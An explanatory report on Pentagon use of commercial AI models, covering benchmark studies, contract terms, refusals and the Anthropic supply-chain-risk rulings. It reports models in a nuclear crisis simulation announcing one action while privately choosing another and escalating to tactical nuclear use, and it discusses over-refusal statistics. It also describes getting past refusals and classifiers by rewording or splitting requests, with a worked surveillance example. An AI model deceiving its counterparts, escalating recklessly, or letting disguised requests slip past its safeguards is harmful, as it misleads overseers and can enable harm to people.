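*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tactical decisions and compliance with the laws of war, using anonymous scenarios based on 136 real conflicts since 1945. The models included one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none from xAI. Three AI judges scored the answers using checklists written by experts in military law.

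| Model | Lawful recommendations | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |

The percentages in the middle column are shares of the occasions on which a legal limit applied. Disproportionate force was the most common violation across all nine models, at 38 percent, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27 percent. Models usually broke a rule because they had not noticed that it applied. Models that refused more often were not more lawful when they did answer. Refusals depended partly on geography. The three companies' models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one set in the former Soviet Union.

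Decisions were also worse in harder settings. Claude's score fell from 0.94 out of 1 in open terrain to 0.80 in cities. Small models that can run on a laptop, which might suit units without a reliable connection, gave lawful recommendations less than 40 percent of the time. One weakness of the study is that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro were two of the three judges, so they helped grade their own answers.

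### Nuclear crises and the limits of simulation

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied escalation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action, and privately chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

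At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the storylines from that of the deadlines. A model that seems restrained in one test could still act very differently when the description of the crisis changes.

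The 95 percent figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a real crisis. The scenarios were fictional, the games had winners and losers, and some instructions, such as a warning that an opportunity "may not come again", encouraged boldness. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He stresses that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

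In Maven or on GenAI.mil, a model is supposed to advise a person, who can ask for other options, consult colleagues or ignore the answer. A bad recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it, so a model's error rate in a simulation doesn't measure how often a headquarters using it would err. But the findings about how models fail may apply. If a deadline in the prompt makes a model more aggressive, an officer who asks for options before a deadline may get a more aggressive list. Omissions may be harder to catch than false statements, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

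None of the three experiments measured what people do with a model's advice. A more direct test would give officers similar problems under realistic time pressure, with and without a model, plant some errors in the model's answers, and count how many the officers caught. It would also show whether the model helped them notice things they would have missed without it.

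## What limits apply to military use

OpenAI and Google once prohibited much of the work they later agreed to do for the Pentagon. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024. Google pulled out of Project Maven, the Pentagon program to generate targets and other battlefield intelligence with AI, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). Until 2025, Google's rules also excluded surveillance and technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Anthropic sold to the military but excluded certain uses, and xAI announced its July 2025 award without mentioning any restrictions.

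A company can change its own policy at any time, as OpenAI and Google did before the awards. The other limits on the Pentagon are the law and the Department's own policies, the terms of each agreement, the models' refusals, and any control a company keeps over a model after the military starts using it.

### Law and Pentagon policy

The laws of war, the Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind the Pentagon whichever AI model it uses, but most of them are older than the technology. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive pointed out one gap, which is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life",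 and do so for a whole population.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

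The line between the two is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive and the swarm then hunts for individual tanks, it is debatable whether a person selected those targets.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon revised it, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term. The wording is deliberately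 vague because the right amount of human judgment differs between, for example, a ship's missile defenses and an attack in a city. Weapons must also undergo rigorous testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Department could waive some of these reviews.

The exclusions matter more for language models. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A model that suggests targets to an officer, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign, may therefore fall outside the directive, even though its output could affect who dies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends closing this gap by treating the whole chain of software and people that leads to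 a strike as a weapon system.

The Department can also revise its own policy. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 text seems to be the latest public version. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that a hurried rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment, and asked Hegseth how he would prevent this (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress agreed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard on its own.

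In October 2026, GAO published a review of Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Eisner (2026) reported for NPR, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that officials said the projects did not always closely follow the Department's AI guidelines.

### The order for "any lawful use"

In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth tried to make the law the only limit on the military's use of commercial models. He wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

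An ordinary usage policy requires customers to follow the supplier's rules as well as the law. The new term removes the supplier's rules, so the Pentagon could, for example, use a model to choose military targets even if the company's policy forbids it, as long as the law permits it. The Department's own lawyers would normally decide whether a use is legal, and because much of the work is classified, few outsiders would know enough to disagree.

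Hegseth did not include the exact wording of the contract term. The Department had not published it by early February, according to government contracts lawyers in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026). They also quote Hegseth's promise in a 12 January speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." That goes further than the contract term, because a company's training may lead a model to refuse requests that the contract permits.

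The memo applies to contracts. The July 2025 agreements are legally a different kind of transaction, but the Pentagon still demanded that Anthropic accept the term.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude through Palantir and, as part of the $200 million pilot, to analyze imagery and other intelligence, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer. Amodei said Anthropic's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He said that, as far as he knew, these exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. In a CBS interview he estimated that the company already supported 98 to 99 percent of potential applications, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. That figure is hard to check, and it doesn't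 show how important the remaining uses are.

The Pentagon wanted to change the terms as it moved to expand the 2025 agreements and put more models on classified networks. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, says Anthropic was willing to keep working under its existing contract, or to end it and help with the transition. But the Pentagon told the company it would work only with suppliers that accepted "any lawful use", and Hegseth demanded a meeting with Amodei.

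Amodei said the Department threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, designate the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its safeguards. That law gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Amodei considered the last two threats contradictory because the Department would be treating Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential. The two positions are in tension, but an official could believe both that a product is essential and that its supplier's conditions make it risky to depend on.

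The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February and sent Anthropic new contract language. Anthropic replied that the new language "made virtually no progress" on either of the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk.

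His two exceptions were narrower than some headlines implied. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but objected to using the models for mass surveillance at home. He also supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" for national defense, but he objected that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making them more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

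### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes the laws that govern them, but they don't elect Anthropic's managers. If each supplier could add its own conditions, a commander's options would depend on which company's model was installed, and a company could change those options by revising its conditions. Under Secretary Emil Michael said "you can't put the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one private company's hands. A soldier in the middle of an operation also needs to know that a tool will keep working.

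Some of the Pentagon's critics share part of this view. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who wants much stricter limits on military AI, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations could make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations".

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is too weak a standard when the law has not caught up with AI. Congress and the courts developed privacy rules when it took many people to follow one person's movements. The need for so much labor protected most Americans even where the law did not. If a model can cheaply track millions of people, that protection disappears without any legislature voting to remove it. Amodei did not want companies to fill this gap permanently. In the CBS interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress should set the guardrails.

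The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Amodei accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was free to choose another supplier. He claimed only that Anthropic could decline to sell a product for two purposes. The Pentagon's argument is strong against a supplier that tries to direct operations, but it doesn't show that every company must sell on the government's terms. Michael's concern is stronger once the military depends on a model, because a supplier's refusal then takes away a tool commanders already have.

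Anthropic's argument is stronger on surveillance than on weapons because the company describes a specific legal gap for purchased data. On weapons, the Pentagon can answer that its directive already requires rigorous testing, so an unreliable model should fail before anyone fields it. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how strictly the Department follows its own rules.

### What OpenAI agreed to

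OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Altman said it reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). The next day OpenAI published excerpts and claimed the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement", including Anthropic's. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms.

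The company listed three red lines. The Pentagon could not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system, in which a government scores its citizens. The contract is less absolute. It begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", a phrase The Decoder identified as the main source of "wiggle room".

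| Subject | What Anthropic demanded | What OpenAI's published terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Military use with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added by 2 March) |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
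| Other decisions | No demand | No high-stakes decisions where the same rules require a person's approval |

The weapons clause applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what another rule already forbids. It may forbid less, since Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the Pentagon could argue that this is not the same as human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions also adds no prohibition beyond existing law and Pentagon policy. Both clauses still have some effect, because a violation would also breach the contract and give OpenAI grounds to end it.

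OpenAI says later changes in the law would not weaken these protections because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, so the testing requirements might still apply if the directive were later loosened. But the clause that limits autonomous weapons refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires, without giving a date. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, it could argue that the contract's limit had loosened too.

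The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with existing legal authorities. Almost any stated purpose or internal rule is a constraint, so the clause also added little. The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman announced stricter terms in early March after widespread criticism. The additions prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal information.

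The new wording in OpenAI's contract appears to prohibit the government from deliberately using the company's models to track Americans with purchased location data, even if such tracking is legal. This wording meets much of Anthropic's objection, and the ban isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. But the restriction begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as exempting lawful monitoring. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for searches for someone else that also pick up Americans.

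The Department also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one to do so. The two clauses OpenAI quoted don't include this assurance, so it isn't clear whether it is part of the contract.

It is not fully clear why the Pentagon accepted these terms after rejecting Anthropic's. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a similar deal. One likely reason is that OpenAI let the law define most of its restrictions, while Anthropic wanted two exclusions that would apply regardless of the law. The March additions weaken that explanation because they come close to one of Anthropic's demands.

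### Google and xAI

Much less is known about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Seven companies, including Google and xAI's parent SpaceX, agreed to "any lawful use" on classified networks, according to NCT, a news site that credits The Guardian. The Pentagon's May announcement used a similar phrase, "lawful operational use". The deals with Anthropic's rivals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models, according to Toh and Mullins.

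If the reports are accurate, the general permission in Google's and xAI's agreements is about as broad as OpenAI's. Either company may also have negotiated exceptions that the public hasn't seen. In July 2026 Senator Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that the Department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The section could cover monitoring by OpenAI, by the Pentagon or by both. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's classified-network agreements.

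### Refusals and the "minimal refusal rates" clause

An AI system can refuse a request that both the law and the contract allow. Developers train models to decline certain requests, or add filters that block a model's input or output. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it for help prioritizing targets for drone strikes.

Refusals can be a serious defect for a military customer, because planning strikes is a normal part of military work and a model that won't discuss it is of little use to planners. The *WARBENCH* and *MA-Bench* results suggest that refusals are also a crude safeguard, since they can block ordinary planning without making the remaining answers more lawful. Users can sometimes avoid a refusal by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

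The Pentagon addressed AI models' refusals in document P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. OpenAI's required deliverables included the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document did not describe which requests the models should stop refusing.

A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept asked only for final, signed documents in its freedom-of-information request, and none of those it received was labelled a draft.

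When the reporters asked whether the refusal clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, then called the reporters. He suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the documents they had received, possibly a draft, and the signed contract. He promised a full account of how the Pentagon had cleared and confirmed the documents by mistake and said he would look into sharing the correct version, but then stopped answering.

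Days later the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Department had proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Department had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Because Bliss said "active", his statement would be true even if the phrase had appeared in an earlier version that a later amendment replaced. Evans made a broader denial, saying OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language.

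The Pentagon had not released the corrected document when The Intercept published its report in September 2026, and no later release appears to be public. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since two drafts of an amendment can have the same number and agencies do release the wrong files. But the signed page and the lawyer's first answer are evidence against it. The government could settle the question by publishing a page or two. The 27 February amendment does not settle it, because the government redacted the text under the same heading.

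Even if the clause was only a draft, it shows that the Pentagon asked for such models. How alarming that is depends on what "minimal" meant. Khlaaf thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards", but it could also have meant a model that answers routine military questions and refuses, for example, to help design a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote on 28 February that it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. A model could fit that description and still refuse far less often than the public version of ChatGPT.

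### Control over a deployed model

A company can also restrict a model by controlling where and how it runs, an approach OpenAI relies on heavily. OpenAI said it would deploy its models to the Pentagon only in the cloud and keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around the model. These include classifiers, programs that label requests or answers so the company can detect or block prohibited ones. OpenAI said it could update the classifiers and use them to verify independently that nobody crossed its red lines.

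The cloud requirement is also OpenAI's main answer to concerns about weapons. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device, such as a computer inside a drone, and that the contract does not allow this. Such a restriction would stop the Pentagon from putting a GPT model in a drone that has to work when an enemy jams its signals. The argument is less persuasive for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle follow instructions from a model in a data center. The requirement also does not restrict software that chooses targets for people to approve, because that software can run in the cloud.

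Anthropic had less of this control over Claude in Maven, because Palantir hosted the model and supplied the surrounding software. Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to limit use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He promised that if the Department dropped the company, Anthropic would try to avoid disrupting military operations during the transition.

President Trump made this kind of control harder to keep in June 2026. His national security memorandum directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* called this the memo's most striking provision. The memo also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these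 policies, as far as the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this order was largely a response to the fight with Anthropic.

The government has good reason to want this rule, since an unannounced update could break a tool during an operation. But the rule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion". If OpenAI tightened a classifier so that its model stopped answering a type of military request, the Pentagon could reasonably call that a material change. It is unclear whether they have revised their agreement since June, or whether the Pentagon lets OpenAI make some changes without asking.

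### One request under all four limits

Suppose a military analyst has a year of location records, bought from a data broker, for two million phones in an American city. The analyst wants a model to find everyone who visited a certain foreign consulate more than twice, combine their movements with purchased browsing records, and write a profile of each person. The stated aim is to find foreign spies.

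The law might allow an analyst to search purchased records for spies. According to Amodei, the government needs no warrant to buy the records. Pentagon rules require a defined foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information, and looking for spies could qualify. The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in law enforcement, would be an obstacle if the analyst wanted to help the local police instead. Trump's June memo prohibits only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it would not stop a search that the Department's lawyers had approved. The privacy organization EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memo's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

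The contracts could produce different answers:

- **Anthropic:** The exclusion it demanded would probably rule the request out, because the model would be assembling profiles from a whole city's data. Amodei did not define "mass", however, so a search of 200 phones would be harder to classify.
- **OpenAI:** The wording of 27 February would probably allow the request, since a search with a stated purpose is not "unconstrained". The March additions seem to prohibit it, because the analyst would be deliberately monitoring Americans with purchased data. The analyst could reply that the search was aimed at foreign spies and included Americans only incidentally.
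- **Google and xAI:** If "any lawful use" is the whole of their terms, the contract would permit whatever the law permits. Any exceptions they negotiated could change the answer.

Any of the models might refuse if the analyst described the task plainly. But a model usually can't check where its data came from or who owns a phone. If the analyst replaced names with device numbers, left out the city, and asked only for a summary of each device's habits, the model might treat the request as an ordinary data-processing job.

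OpenAI's classifiers would face the same difficulty, though they might detect thousands of similar requests in a row. OpenAI could then raise the matter with the Pentagon or end the contract, but blocking the requests might now need government approval. With Claude in Maven, the work would take place inside Palantir's software, which already holds material from data brokers, according to Toh and Mullins. It is unclear what Google or xAI could see or block on classified networks.

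The analyst could use ordinary database software to find the phones that visited an address. A language model would save the most labor by reading thousands of browsing histories and writing the profiles, work that once limited how many people the government could watch.

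## How the Pentagon removed Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Both sides in the later lawsuits agreed that the Pentagon had the right to stop buying from Anthropic and pick another supplier instead. Hegseth made the designation under two laws at once, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. A judge in California struck one down in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The Pentagon needs only one designation to exclude Claude, so the exclusion was still in force in early December.

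### The two laws

Congress wrote section 3252 of title 10 in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a supply-chain risk under this section is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert the system to spy on or disrupt it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces, and in weapons.

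Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must then tell committees in Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The supplier has no right under this section to a hearing beforehand. Lin thought this was presumably because Congress had foreign enemies in mind.

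Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk differs in a few words that turned out to matter. It includes the risk that someone will "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product's design to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but the Secretary can act at once for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) explains that an exclusion can extend to subcontracts and that the supplier has 60 days to challenge it.

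| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems and technology bought for them | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' and subcontractors' work on them |
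| Reviewing court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Lin's case concerned section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit's concerned section 4713. The D.C. Circuit judges cited section 4713 in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

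Neither designation applies to other federal departments. A government-wide ban under the 2018 act would require a separate exclusion order. The government had not issued one by spring 2026, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website.

### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused.

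Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which went much further than either law. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

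The Department produced its justification after Friday, 27 February. The following Monday, 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memo on the risk. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the danger had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

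Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, one for each law. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, "I think we are very close here," but they never closed the deal.

The Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the D.C. Circuit dates it to 6 March. If the order was issued on 6 March, the deadline was 2 September.

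Anthropic filed cases in both courts on 9 March. Its supporters in the Washington case included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases. The government's only outside supporter in that case was the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump.

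On 26 March Lin suspended the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the rulings left Anthropic unable to enter new defense contracts but able to keep working for other agencies.

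### The ruling in California

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still have avoided liability by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment if Anthropic had stayed quiet.

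Lin found much of the evidence in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had listed the company's statements to the press among his reasons for distrusting it. The disputed limits on Claude had already applied for about two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the government's records from before the disagreement became public.

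The government answered that it would have reached the same conclusion about a company that refused privately. This argument has some force, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term and Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by accepting it. But the government weakened its case by also arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, because that risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the term.

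The government's technical argument failed during the case. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It also can't see what military users ask. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Department and cloud providers test before approving. The government then argued that a future version might be "poisoned", meaning deliberately corrupted before delivery. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could hide something in an update, and that nothing in the record suggested Anthropic would.

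She also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition, which in her reading targets "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, none of which discussed a milder measure. The risk assessment came from Michael, the Department's negotiator, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI, but the Department had not changed the regulations.

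Anthropic had also received no notice and no chance to correct the memo's account of its technology, which Lin considered a violation of due process. The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said the Pentagon remained "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

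### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The outcome depended largely on whether a supply-chain risk under section 4713 requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas read the law's words in their ordinary sense, in which to "manipulate" can mean simply to control something skillfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic could pose a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA quotes the opinion.

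The court then found enough evidence that Claude met this definition. Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

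Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and given them little weight. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security customers. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's role in an operation, but Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection. The Pentagon was also concerned about a December 2025 conversation in which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander under attack could reasonably see it as a veto.

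On free speech, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. The judges also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. They gave the Pentagon considerable deference on national security, writing that it was for the president and the Secretary to "balance the competing risks".

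Henderson used the same methods of interpretation, along with the law's history in Congress, and concluded that the law targeted "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions the Department considers unreasonable is a risk.

Her objection is strong because the majority's reading could apply to other suppliers. OpenAI controls the filters around its models, which gives it more power to block requests than Anthropic had. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic relied on a contract it could not enforce technically. If motives don't matter, OpenAI's arrangement could also count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon has shown no sign that it plans to treat it as one, but any supplier that negotiates limits now has to consider the possibility.

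The majority's best point is that a model that refuses an urgent request can get people killed, whether its developer meant harm or was trying to be careful. That is a good reason not to use the model, but a weaker one for a formal national security designation, since the Department could simply have changed suppliers, as Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, Axios reported.

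### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

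The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, and it appears not to have done so by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, Samuel Morse predicts that the full court will probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. However, appeals courts grant few such requests, and the section 4713 designation remains in force while Anthropic waits.

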